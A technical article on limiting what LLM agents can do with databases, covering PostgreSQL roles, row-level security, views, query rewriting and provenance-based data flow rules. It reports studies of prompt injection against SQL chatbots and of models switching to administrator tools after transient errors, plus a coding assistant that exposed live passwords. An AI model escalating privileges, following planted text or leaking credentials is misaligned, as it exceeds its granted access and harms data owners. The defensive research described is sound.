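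A task's permissions should be set from the user's request before the agent reads any data that an attacker could have written, because instructions planted in that data could widen them. This is difficult with follow-up requests, since the conversation may already contain such data. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that clearing the conversation and working out the permissions again is secure but loses the earlier work. Mistakes in setting a task's permissions do less damage if the user's and the agent's own limits are also enforced, because even a task with far too many permissions can then do only what the user and the agent are both allowed to do.

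### How identity reaches the database

The database can apply the analyst's permissions only if the query is linked to the analyst. A simple method is to use a session variable, a value attached to the connection. The application logs in through a shared account and sets the variable to the current user, and the database's access rules read it. In a workshop example from Oracle, two users of a supply-chain database have different security clearances and are authorised for different oceans. The application sets the user's identity, and the rules use it to filter the rows returned.

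This works with an ordinary connection pool, but the database relies on the application to set the variable correctly. If the application doesn't reset it before reusing a connection for another user, the next query runs with the previous user's access. The generated query must also be unable to change the variable.

Signed tokens let the database check a user's identity for itself. Oracle's *End-User Security Context*, part of its Deep Data Security documentation, describes how this works. The software that connects the application to the database attaches two tokens to each request, one for the user and one for the application. The database checks that a trusted identity provider signed them, that they were meant for this database and that they haven't expired, which typically happens after about an hour. It then replaces the permissions of the connection's account with the user's. That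 account needs little more than the right to open a session and set up the user's security context.

The application can still use a connection pool, because the database replaces the context when a connection passes from one user to another. Oracle's *Deep Data Security FAQ* (2026) adds that the audit log can attribute each action to the end user. Oracle describes the effect on performance as negligible but warns that badly written access rules can stop the database from using its indexes efficiently.

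The protection covers only queries that arrive with the user's identity. Many agents reach databases through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and that server has to authenticate the user and pass the identity on. Organisations can exempt older applications that need full access, which makes it easier to add an agent to an existing system, but an agent that could act through an exempt application would get full access as well. Oracle can apply its rules to data catalogued in Snowflake and Databricks, two cloud data platforms, when the data appears as external tables in an Oracle database. A query sent straight to either platform depends on that platform's own permissions.

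Oracle also lets an application briefly exceed the user's permissions. In its example, a product marketing manager may see a product's total sales but not individual orders. The application switches on an extra role, runs a summary query and switches the role off again. The role can read the whole table of order lines, so only the query restricts the result to totals. If a model could write its own query while the role was active, it could retrieve individual orders. Oracle's brief recommends limiting the use of such extra roles to trusted application workflows that agent-written SQL can't trigger.

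### Whether models choose the least powerful tool

An agent may have several tools that can do the same job with different amounts of authority. Broad credentials would be less dangerous if models reliably chose the least powerful tool that would work. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has a task and six tools that can all complete it, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones.

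The first call to each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error and a second call succeeds, while the higher-privilege tools work on the first call. In one scenario, a small model had to enrol a student in a course. It tried the normal enrolment tool, which was briefly unavailable, and then used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the model used a higher-privilege tool within five turns, before trying all the lower-privilege ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. In the database scenarios, the rate was 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9.6% for GPT-5.2, 26.5% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 66.3% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Errors often triggered the move to a higher-privilege tool. GPT-5.2 made 53 over-privileged choices across all subjects: 5 immediately, 13 after trying one lower-privilege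 tool and 35 after trying two.

General safety training didn't fix the problem. One method cut a small Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate at which the model chose over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests is a different skill from choosing a tool with limited privileges for a harmless task. Training on tool privileges worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with almost no loss of general ability. But the training and test scenarios had the same design, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools.

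A cheaper idea is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. They labelled each tool "read", "write" or "administer" and gave it a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They also tested an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry tools at the same level first. As a control, they added labels of the same format that gave only response times. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most:

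| Condition | Used a higher-privilege tool before trying all lower ones | Used a higher-privilege tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response-time labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Privilege labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halve the problem by Yang and colleagues' measure (first column) but barely change the second column. With labels alone, the model usually tried all three lower-privilege tools once and then used a higher-privilege one, although any of the three would have worked on a second attempt. The instruction helped more, probably because it told the model to retry.

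Other models behaved differently. With both kinds of help, the rate at which GPT-5.2 used higher-privilege tools at any point fell from 16.0% to 2.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used them even without help, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. For a database agent, stopping and reporting may be the best response. With labels, Llama-3.1-8B's use of higher-privilege tools fell from 12.9% to 3.9%, but part of that apparent improvement came from not finishing tasks, as its completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%.

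The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Llama's over-privileged rate was 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second. Newer models may also choose better. Even so, Parkinson and colleagues regard labels as a complement to enforcement, and their results support that view. Labels can also mislead, since they kept most of their effect on two small models when 30% of the costs were random. An attacker who can edit tool descriptions could exploit this. Leaving the administrator's connection out of an agent's tools is safer than providing it for emergencies and relying on the model not to use it.

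### Keeping credentials away from the model

Even a narrow credential is dangerous if it leaks, because whoever finds it can use it without going through the agent. A model can repeat anything in its context in an answer, a tool call or code it writes. It can also read files in its working folder, and the application may save the whole conversation.

This can happen without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes an AI coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, and instead read all the variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. In their case studies, Christodorescu and colleagues classify leaks of secrets from Devin, another coding agent, as failures of both least privilege and control over where information flows.

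Saved approvals can also expose database passwords. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers approve a command and choose not to be asked again. It keeps these approvals in a settings file, which can end up containing passwords from the commands, and some developers have published these files with their code. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 different secrets, including database passwords, in 1,994 public code repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives a slightly lower total, with 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and 1,160 in shared settings, older versions of the code and saved conversations with agents. Deleting a password from the current version of a file can leave it in older versions, so its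 owner has to replace it.

A safer design puts the credential in a separate program that the model can call but can't inspect. The model sends a query, and the program runs it with the credential and returns only the rows or an error message with connection details removed. If the agent can also run code, this program has to be outside the environment where the code runs, or the code could read the credential from a file or memory.

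The separate program needs a way to get its own credentials. Surapani and colleagues recommend giving it an initial identity that proves only which program it is. It receives permission to query the data only after another service has checked the user, the policy and the requested action. A thief who copied the initial credential would still have to pass those checks.

Hiding a credential from the model prevents the model from revealing it, but queries the model sends through the program still run with the credential's authority. If the program logs in as an administrator, an injected query can do as much damage as one sent by someone who knows the password.

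## Limiting the operations, columns and rows a query can touch

A credential restricts a query only as far as the permissions behind it do. PostgreSQL can limit a role to certain commands, columns or rows, and the finer limits take more care to set up. This small `sales` table, in which `cost` is what the company paid for the goods, shows the effect of each one:

| sale_id | emp_id | region | amount | cost |
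|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | north | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 7 | north | 300 | 210 |
| 3 | 8 | south | 500 | 320 |
| 4 | 9 | south | 700 | 480 |

Suppose the sales analyst now works only on the northern region and shouldn't see the cost of any individual sale.

### Read-only access

The coarsest useful limit is a role that can only read:

```sql
CREATE ROLE analyst;
GRANT SELECT ON sales TO analyst;
```

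If someone asks a model to correct the first sale to $120, it might write `UPDATE sales SET amount = 120` without specifying the sale. If the table's owner runs that command, all four amounts become 120, but if `analyst` runs it, the database returns an error and changes nothing. The analyst can still read every row and column, including `cost`.

This role can do slightly more than its one grant allows. According to PostgreSQL's *GRANT*, a role has the permissions granted to it directly, to any role it belongs to and to PUBLIC, which means every role. By default, PUBLIC can run functions and create temporary tables.

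Permissions don't restrict a superuser, and a table's owner can always delete the table, so generated queries should run under an account that is neither. Pedro and colleagues print sample chatbot code that logs in as `postgres`, the usual name of the superuser.

A builder can also run the query in a read-only transaction. (A transaction is a group of commands that the database completes or cancels together.) PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists what this mode refuses, including commands that change ordinary tables, create or delete objects, or grant permissions. A third option is to send the query to a read replica, a copy of the database that continually receives changes from the main server. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* describes how such a copy behaves. The three options leave different things possible:

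| Can a query still do this? | SELECT-only role | Read-only transaction | Read replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an ordinary table directly | No | No | No |
| Change one through a function that has its owner's permissions | Yes | No | No |
| Use temporary tables | Yes, by default | Only existing ones | No |
| Send notifications to other database sessions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change a remote database through an extension the role may use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
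| See the latest data | Yes | Yes | After a delay |

If the application makes read-only mode the default for a session, a later command can override the default for a single transaction. A replica can't leave read-only mode while it is copying the main server, but if the main server fails and the replica takes over, existing connections stay open and can then change data. A SELECT-only role is therefore worth having in both cases.

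Replicas keep heavy reports off the main server, but the database may cancel a long query on a replica if it conflicts with incoming changes. The application can then try again. A replica can also lag behind the main server, so an agent that reads it just after someone corrects a sale may find the old amount and propose the same correction again.

### Permissions on columns

To close `cost`, the administrator replaces the permission on the whole table with a list of columns:

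```sql
REVOKE SELECT ON sales FROM analyst;
GRANT SELECT (sale_id, emp_id, region, amount) ON sales TO analyst;
```

| Query | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT sale_id, amount FROM sales` | Four rows | The same four rows |
| `SELECT * FROM sales` | Four rows with all five columns | Error |
| `SELECT AVG(cost) FROM sales` | 267.50 | Error |

The first command is essential because, according to PostgreSQL's documentation, revoking a permission on one column doesn't affect a permission on the whole table. If an administrator left the table permission in place and revoked only `cost`, the analyst could still read that column, and nothing would look wrong until someone queried it.

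If a user is barred from reading even one column of a table, a request for all its columns fails entirely. In the worked example in PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a user who may read eight of a table's nine columns, all but the password hash, gets a "permission denied" error for the table. An agent that receives this error may wrongly treat the whole table as off limits, so the application should tell it which columns it may read. LangChain's default prompt, which Pedro and colleagues reproduce, already includes an instruction never to request every column.

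### Views

Column permissions can't let the analyst see average costs while hiding individual ones. A view can:

```sql
CREATE VIEW region_costs AS
SELECT region, AVG(cost) AS average_cost
FROM sales GROUP BY region;

GRANT SELECT ON region_costs TO analyst;
```

| region | average_cost |
|---|---|
| north | 135 |
| south | 400 |

The analyst can read these two rows but still gets an error when querying `cost` in the original table. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* explains that the database checks the analyst's permission to use the view, then the view owner's permission to read the underlying table. In the manual's example, an office assistant can read a phone list through a view that shows every person's name but leaves private numbers blank.

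Using a view to hide whole rows is less reliable. To run a query quickly, the database may evaluate a condition from the user's query before it applies the view's filter. If that condition calls a function that reports its input in a message, values from hidden rows can leak. *Redundancy and information leakage in fine-grained access control* identifies the same problem with user-written functions and error messages in most systems that replace tables with views.

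Setting the view's `security_barrier` option makes the database apply the view's filter first, except with functions marked as unable to leak their input. The query may then run far more slowly, because the database has to reject some faster plans. PostgreSQL's documentation notes that even with the option on, users might infer something about hidden rows from query plans or running times. If that matters, it recommends giving no access to the data at all.

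### Row-level security

Row-level security attaches the filter to the table itself. In this example, the application has already set a session variable, `app.region`, to the analyst's region:

```sql
ALTER TABLE sales ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_region ON sales TO analyst
USING (region = current_setting('app.region'));
```

Before the policy, `SELECT sale_id, region, amount FROM sales` returned four rows. Now it returns two:

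| sale_id | region | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | north | 100 |
| 2 | north | 300 |

The database tests the policy on each row before applying the query's conditions, with the same exception for functions that can't leak data. It excludes every row for which the result isn't true.

Policies can also limit the damage from a badly written change. Suppose the analyst's role has permission to update `amount` and `region`. The careless command that sets every amount to 120 would now change only the two northern sales. Trying to change sale 3 would affect no rows and produce no error. Trying to move sale 1 to the south would fail with an error, because the policy also applies to the new version of the row.

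Adding a second policy can expose more rows instead of fewer, because PostgreSQL by default shows a row if any policy allows it. Suppose the builder wants to limit a particular task to sales of at least $200 and adds a policy with that condition. The existing policy allows sale 1 because it is in the north, and the new one allows the other three because they are at least $200, so the analyst would see all four. If the builder marks the new policy as restrictive, a row has to meet both conditions, and only sale 2 remains. Restrictive policies are therefore the right way to combine a user's limits with those of the agent and the task.

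Some operations ignore row policies. TRUNCATE, which empties a table, is one, so the role shouldn't have permission to use it. Checks for duplicate values also ignore the policies, so a rejected duplicate can reveal that a hidden row exists.

Policies that look up permissions in another table need extra care. PostgreSQL's documentation describes a case in which an administrator lowers a user's clearance and changes a secret record at the same time. A query in progress can check the user's old clearance but return the updated record. Policies that use only values in the row avoid this problem and run faster.

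### Parameterised views and query rewriting

A parameterised view has a gap that the system fills in with the current user's details. Byun (2004), in *Access Control by Query Modification*, gives the example of a view called `MyGrades`, which selects the rows of a grades table that match the user's student number. A similar `MySales` view could show the sale number and amount for the user's region:

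| User's region | Rows in `sales` | Rows in `MySales` |
|---|---|---|
| north | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 and 2, without `cost` |
| south | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 and 4, without `cost` |

If a role can read a view but not the underlying table, the view's definition limits both the rows and the columns the role can read. Like any view that hides rows, the view needs protection against functions that leak them.

Software can also add the filter to each query. Byun traces this method to work by Stonebraker and Wong in 1974. In one example, Smith is allowed to see only his own record but asks for Jones's salary. The system adds the condition that the name must be Smith. No record can match both names, so the query returns nothing.

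The rewriter that Pedro and colleagues built for LangChain replaces each protected table with a filtered subquery. If the model asks for the average sale, the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT AVG(amount) FROM (
  SELECT * FROM sales WHERE region = 'north'
) AS permitted_sales;
```

The original query would return 400, and this one returns 200. The method works even when the application has only a shared account. But it protects only the tables the developer has listed, and the parser has to find every reference to them. Row-level security applies to a table however the query reaches it, apart from the exemptions described below.

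PAR Technology's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security* describes a commercial system that adds the filters before the model writes anything. PAR makes software for more than 300 restaurant businesses, which share a database. In the system's first version, the model wrote complete queries, including the filters, and PAR concluded that a model could apply the right filter ten thousand times and then omit it.

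In the current version, ordinary code uses the user's verified identity to build filtered, temporary versions of the tables. The model sees only their column names and types, and writes a query that the system attaches to the filters. A question about last week's total sales returns $84,000 for a franchise owner with two restaurants and $9.2 million for a brand manager responsible for 200.

Models sometimes guess real names they haven't been shown, as Fei and colleagues found with hidden columns, so PAR's claim that the model can't refer to a table it hasn't seen is too strong. The database account also needs some way to read the underlying tables to build the filtered versions. A builder using this design should therefore make the database or a parser reject any direct reference to the underlying tables in the model's query.

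### An early comparison of defences

Pedro and colleagues compared four defences against the same set of attacks in a study published under a new title at a 2025 software engineering conference. They first tested seven models from 2023, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, with LangChain 0.0.189. Every model that could run the chatbot reliably was vulnerable. GPT-4 was the most resistant, and they couldn't reproduce one of the attacks, which needed several queries, on that model.

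They then added a chatbot to an existing online bookshop and filled its PostgreSQL database with about 212,000 books and 2 million reviews. The defences were a role with SELECT only, query rewriting, a second model as a guard, and preloading, which puts the user's own data in the prompt so that the chatbot doesn't need to query for it. The guard read the results of each query before the main model did, and stopped the process if they appeared to contain planted instructions. With GPT-3.5 running the chatbot, the defences stopped these attacks:

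| Outcome of the attack | SELECT-only role | Rewriting | Preloading | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a table | Stopped | | | |
| Changes a record | Stopped | | | |
| Reads a whole table | | Stopped | Stopped | |
| Writes despite a ban in the prompt | Stopped | | | |
| Reads despite a ban in the prompt | | Stopped | Stopped | |
| Planted text falsifies an answer | | | | Stopped |
| Planted text causes a write | Stopped | | | Stopped |

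The role added almost no delay. Preloading took 0.7 milliseconds on average and rewriting took 1.87. The guard added about 0.4 seconds to questions that otherwise took between 1.6 and 5.2 seconds, which was noticeable but tolerable. Pedro and colleagues consider the guard only a partial defence because planted text can mislead it too.

The models are now old, but the result for the SELECT-only role doesn't depend on which model writes the query. The evidence for the other defences is weaker. Seven example attacks on one application can't show how well a rewriter handles unusual SQL. With preloading, the model can still query someone else's data through the database connection unless the builder removes its access to those tables.

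The study understates what permissions can do. Its PostgreSQL 14 database supports both column permissions and row-level security, but the study says that "permissions can only be applied at the table level" and gives this as a reason to rewrite queries. That limit applied in version 8.3, according to PostgreSQL's *column_privileges*. In the study's main example of rewriting, a user may read only their own email address, which a row policy could enforce inside the database.

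### Common mistakes and their symptoms

Many applications create their tables and run their queries with the same login. That login owns the tables, and owners are normally exempt from row policies. With that login, the analyst in the example above would see all four sales, with no error or warning. The administrator can use `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` to apply the policies to the owner, but superusers and roles with permission to bypass row policies remain exempt. Tests have to use the role that will run the generated queries, since the owner may see rows that the analyst can't.

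A view can expose rows that a policy hides from the user. By default, a view uses its owner's row policies, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE VIEW*. The `region_costs` view would therefore still show the southern average after the new policy limited the analyst to the north. The company may want that. If it doesn't, adding a regional filter to the view's definition would work better than setting the `security_invoker` option, which makes the view use the caller's permissions. With that option, the analyst would need permission to read `cost`, which defeats the purpose of the view.

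PostgreSQL functions marked SECURITY DEFINER run with their owner's permissions, which can create a similar gap. A role that can't read `cost` directly might get the same figure by calling such a function. Because every role can run new functions by default, the administrator should revoke that permission in the same transaction that creates the function. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* (2019) also quotes the manual's advice to control where the function looks for tables and other functions, so that an untrusted user can't substitute their own.

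A missing session variable usually has the opposite effect. If `app.region` has no value, the policy may raise an error or match no rows. In the second case, a query that counts sales returns 0, and the analyst reads in the model's answer that there were no sales. A table with row-level security switched on but no policy also returns no rows. The application can catch a missing variable by checking that `app.region` has a value before it runs the query. Read-only access doesn't stop generated SQL from changing the variable, since even a replica accepts the SET command.

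### Filtering compared with refusing

A row filter can work exactly as designed and still produce a wrong answer. Suppose the northern analyst asks two questions about the company as a whole:

| Question | Correct answer | Answer after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| What is the company's average sale? | $400 | $200 |
| Which northern sales are above the company average? | None | Sale 2, for $300 |

The second answer is especially misleading because it contains only data that the analyst is allowed to see. The database has compared sale 2 with the northern average, but the result doesn't show this. The model will probably repeat the wording of the question and describe that average as the company's.

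In *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004) propose a different approach, in which a query is valid if the user's authorised views contain enough information to answer it. As Byun explains, they contrast two models. In the "Truman model", named after the film *The Truman Show*, the system silently changes each query so that it reads only the user's part of the database. In the "non-Truman model", the system either runs the query unchanged or refuses it and tells the user.

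To state the test precisely, let *V*(*D*) be what the user's views show when the database is in state *D*. A query *Q* is unconditionally valid if some query *Q′* that uses only the views always gives the same result:

*Q*(*D*) = *Q′*(*V*(*D*)) for every *D*

If the analyst's view contains all northern sales, a query for the northern average passes this test. A query for the company average fails, because southern sales could change the answer without changing anything in the view.

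Some queries are valid only for the data the database holds at the time. In Byun's example, a user may see the average grade for any course with more than ten students, and asks for the average in course 101. The query is valid only if course 101 has more than ten students. Under this conditional form of the test, *Q* and *Q′* must return the same result on every possible database that would give the user's views their current contents. Since the test has the same outcome for all those databases, a refusal based on it reveals nothing that the views don't.

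Deciding whether a suitable *Q′* exists is the hard part, and it is closely related to query containment. Zhang and Mendelzon's *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment* studies the conditional case and gives an algorithm for testing containment. A practical system could use simpler rules that sometimes refuse a valid query.

If the application sets `row_security` to off, PostgreSQL raises an error when a policy would filter a query, instead of leaving out rows. The manual recommends this for backups, where missing rows could be disastrous. It is less suitable for everyday questions because it also blocks queries that ask only for rows the user may see, such as northern sales.

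Filtering suits PAR's franchise owner, who presumably means their own restaurants when asking for total sales. Refusing is better when the question is about the whole company. An application that can't tell these two kinds of question apart can at least generate a label from the filter it applied, such as "northern region only", and attach it to every answer. A model asked to write the label might omit it or get it wrong.

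### Fixed and structured queries

Developers can avoid many of these problems by not letting the model write SQL. With fixed queries, they write and test the queries in advance, and the model chooses one and fills in values such as a region or a date. The database treats those values as data, so they can't add a table or a command. A structured interface is more flexible because the model can combine approved measures, groupings and filters, and ordinary code turns its selection into SQL.

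The database team could answer the analyst's original question about departments with a fixed query that divides each department's total sales by its number of employees. This also avoids the mistake of averaging individual sales. In PostgreSQL, they could put the query in a function that runs with its owner's permissions. The analyst's role would be allowed to run the function but not to read the `employees` table.

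The analyst might then ask for the same figures, but only for employees who joined this year. If the function has no setting for joining dates, the system can't answer, although a model that could write SQL might answer in seconds. Someone has to add the option, test it and decide whether the more detailed figures are safe to release. Fixed queries therefore suit a business with predictable questions better than an analyst exploring unfamiliar data.

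Before generating SQL, PAR's system checks whether the question matches a business measure it supports. "Total sales" could mean the amount of money or the number of sales, so the system asks which one the user wants. If someone asks for everything about every business, it replies with a list of supported measures. A model still writes the SQL for accepted questions, which gives it more freedom than a fixed query would.

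A language model performs this check and could accept a question it should reject, although PAR Technology describes all its layers of protection as deterministic. The check improves accuracy and stops some bad requests early, but the filtered tables still have to limit what the query can read when the check fails.

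## Controlling how permitted data may be combined and released

Permissions, views and row filters control which data a query can read, but some policies depend on what the query does with that data. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) describes a finance company that lets an analyst read its advisory records and its trading records but forbids combining them, to prevent conflicts of interest and insider trading. If the analyst's role can read both tables, the database will also let the analyst join them.

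Some rules forbid an average instead of a join. The Every Student Succeeds Act, a US education law, requires schools to report test results separately for groups such as ethnicities (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025, *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*). An analyst who averages all the students together has read only permitted data, but publishing that average would break the law.

A view such as `region_costs` can show averages while hiding individual rows, but an average can still describe a single person. In the `sales` table above, employee 7 made both northern sales, so the northern average is that employee's average.

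### Minimum group sizes

Several commercial databases can require a query to combine data from enough people. Under the rules in Snowflake's *Aggregation policies*, an administrator sets a minimum group size, and Snowflake merges smaller groups into a remainder group with a blank label. By default the minimum counts records. Snowflake's *Implementing entity-level privacy with aggregation policies* describes how to count distinct people or households instead. With a minimum of two, the choice matters for the `sales` table:

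| Region | Average sale | Sales | Employees | Passes if counting sales | Passes if counting employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | $200 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| south | $600 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

AWS Clean Rooms, a service for analysing data from several organisations together, suppresses results that cover too few people. According to AWS's *Minimum aggregation thresholds*, the data's owner can set the minimum anywhere from 2 to 100,000. Google Cloud's *Restrict data access using analysis rules* explains that BigQuery attaches such rules to a view and returns an error if a query breaks them.

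Products also have some rules about joins. Snowflake's *join policies* let an owner require every query on a shared table to join it to another table, so a business partner can look for common customers but can't simply copy the list. The finance company needs the opposite rule. A tax rule such as "deduct at most half of a meal" fits none of these types.

### Tracing a result to its source rows

Data Flow Control, developed at Columbia University, is a more general method. An administrator writes rules about each result's provenance, which is the record of the rows that contributed to it.

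Suppose a query joins employee 7's row in the `employees` table, *e*, to that employee's two sales, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and adds up the amounts. The answer is $400. In the notation that Summers and Wu use, multiplication means that rows were joined and addition means that several rows or combinations contributed:

*e*·*s*₁ + *e*·*s*₂

To save work, the database might add the two sales first and then join the total to the employee:

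*e*·(*s*₁ + *s*₂)

The answer is still $400, but the first expression contains four symbols and the second contains three. A rule requiring at least four symbols would therefore allow the query under one plan and reject it under the other. The database chooses the plan, and whoever writes the rule can't know which one it will choose.

Data Flow Control avoids this by multiplying out every expression and applying the rules to the resulting list of combinations, here (*e*, *s*₁) and (*e*, *s*₂). If *M*(*o*) is this list for a result row *o*, and *B* is the rule's condition, then *o* passes when *B*(*M*(*o*)) is true. This rule requires every result from `sales` to cover at least two employees:

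```
SOURCE sales
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT sales.emp_id) >= 2
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

With REMOVE, the analyst gets the southern average but not the northern one, while KILL makes the whole query fail. A rule can also refer to other tables, for example to exempt administrators.

A rule applies only to queries that read all of the rule's source tables. The finance company could therefore name both the advisory and the trading table as sources and set a condition that always fails. The analyst could still query either table alone, but any query that read both would fail.

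### The tax rule with amounts

In the main example, an agent goes through a user's receipts and adds business expenses to a tax return. US law generally limits the deduction for a business meal to 50%. Access control can't enforce this limit, because the agent has to read every receipt. According to *Data Flow Control* (2026), a post from DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind the method, an ordinary constraint on the `Expenses` table can't enforce it either, because the category "meal" is stored in `Receipts`.

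The Data Flow Control rule applies to any query that reads `Receipts` and writes to `Expenses`. Its condition is that the receipt isn't for a meal or that the business share is at most 50%. Suppose the agent submits three expenses in one query (the amounts are illustrative):

| Receipt | Category | Cost | Business share entered | Deduction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer paper | Office | $40 | 100% | $40 | Inserted |
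| Train ticket | Travel | $90 | 100% | $90 | Inserted |
| Steak dinner | Meal | $120 | 100% | $120 | Left out |

The database inserts the first two rows, and the agent receives a warning about the third. If the agent resubmits the dinner at 50%, the rule allows a $60 deduction. If the agent ignores the warning, the user loses a deduction they were entitled to.

Another rule is meant to block invented expenses. Any query that writes to `Expenses` must also read from `Receipts`, and each expense must have the same identifier as the receipt it came from. If the agent invents an expense for a Porsche, the database cancels the query. But the published rule compares only the identifiers, so an expense with a real receipt's identifier and the wrong cost would pass unless the administrator added a condition on cost.

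The meal rule is also only as reliable as the category column. If users type their own categories, the condition can call a language model to classify each one as a meal or not. The database still applies the rule to every row, but the result for each row depends on the model's classification.

### Evaluating the rule inside the query

The obvious way to enforce these rules is to record the full provenance of every result and then check it. According to Summers and Wu, recording provenance makes queries anywhere from 20% to 10,000 times slower. Their software, Passant, rewrites the query so that the database calculates only what the rule needs. For the two-employee rule, the effect is the same as adding a line to the analyst's query:

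```sql
SELECT region, AVG(amount)
FROM sales
GROUP BY region
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT emp_id) >= 2;
```

The database counts employees while it groups the sales. In longer queries, Passant carries partial counts, sums or maximums from one step to the next. This doesn't work for every condition. For instance, if a rule uses the largest sum of two columns from different tables, part of the query needs a slower method.

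Summers and Wu tested Passant on TPC-H, a standard set of business queries about orders and suppliers. Their rule never removed rows, which should be the slowest case because removing rows can save later work. In the DuckDB database, the fastest rewriting method added close to 0% to the running time of most queries, and less than 10% to all but one. Recording provenance by conventional rewriting slowed two of the queries by between 2,000% and 75,000%.

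The exception was Q4, which checks whether each order has at least one matching item. A database can normally stop looking at the first match, but Passant has to replace this check with a full join so that the rule covers all the contributing rows, and this slows the query down.

The rewritten queries also ran on Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server. Average overhead across the benchmark was around zero on all five engines, and Umbra ran the queries faster with the rule than without it. These results cover one simple rule on a benchmark, but they suggest that performance is no reason to leave such rules off.

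Having many rules doesn't have to slow a query if the rules have the same form. When a million people each set a minimum group size for results that use their data, Passant enforces only the largest minimum. The check stays fast, but one person who demands a minimum of 10,000 sets the limit for everyone. A more selective rule, such as "mix my data with at least ten other people's or leave it out", can make enforcement NP-hard.

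Passant works outside the database, so a builder has to make sure that the agent has no direct connection to the same tables.

### Database rules compared with language models as judges

In one of two tests comparing their rules with language models, Summers and Wu had the models judge whether 13 TPC-H queries broke simple rules, such as a maximum average quantity of 30. The models saw the query, the rule and the first 100 rows of the result. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 took 0.8 to 2.2 seconds and reached an F1 score of 0.4 out of 1. The database rules were always correct.

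DAPLab later repeated the exercise with the meal rule, testing each model setting on ten queries, five of which broke the rule. The best accuracy was 50%, which GPT-5.5 reached by rejecting every query.

Both tests put the models at a disadvantage, because a query and its result may not be enough to determine which input rows contributed. A more capable model would have the same difficulty, so the tests are better evidence about what information a judge needs than about how well models reason.

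The other comparison was much easier. A table held 1,000 items, each in state A, B or C. An item could move from A to B and from B to A or C, but could never leave C. Of 1,000 attempted updates, 30% broke these rules. GPT-5.2 and the database rule both blocked every invalid update and allowed every valid one, but the database rule was about a hundred times faster. For a short, explicit rule like this, the reasons to use the database are its speed and the guarantee that it will check later updates the same way.

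### What a rule on one query misses

The guarantee covers single, monotonic queries written in SQL-92, the 1992 version of the standard. A query is monotonic if adding rows to the database can't remove rows from its result. A search for customers who have no orders isn't monotonic, because adding an order can remove a customer from the result. Researchers also haven't agreed on which rows "contributed" to a customer's having no orders. The guarantee doesn't cover recursive queries or window functions, which compare a row with its neighbours, either.

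Rules don't yet follow data through an intermediate table, though DAPLab lists this as future work. If an agent copies receipts to a working table and later fills `Expenses` from there, the second query doesn't read `Receipts`, so the meal rule doesn't apply. In the tax example, the rule against invented expenses would still reject the second query, because every write to `Expenses` must read from `Receipts`.

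The ban on combining advisory and trading records has a similar gap, because the analyst, or an agent running Python code, could fetch each table with a separate query and match the records afterwards. Allowing queries to return only totals from each table would make this harder, but totals can still reveal individual values.

### How two totals reveal one person's value

Ang and colleagues describe an agent that asks for a department's travel expenses and then for the same total without one employee. Suppose the department has five people:

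| Employee | Travel expenses |
|---|---|
| Ana | $200 |
| Ben | $150 |
| Chloe | $300 |
| Dev | $250 |
| Ella | $400 |

The first total is $1,300 and covers five people. The second, without Ella, is $900 and covers four. Both would meet the minimum group size of three that a US federal committee on statistics requires for public reports. Subtracting the second from the first gives Ella's expenses, $400.

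AWS gives a similar example with salaries in its documentation, and points out that requiring a minimum number of people in each query doesn't prevent this. Raising the minimum doesn't help either, because in a company of 1,000 people, subtracting the total for 999 from the total for all 1,000 reveals the remaining person's value just as precisely. This can happen unintentionally, for example when a manager asks what the department would have spent without Ella's conference trip.

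### Keeping a history of queries

One remedy is to record what each user has already learned and refuse a query if its answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal restricted information. The system would answer the first question about travel expenses and refuse the second. The answers stay exact, but whether a user gets one depends on what they asked before. Two colleagues could also ask one question each and combine the answers, so the history has to cover everyone who might share results.

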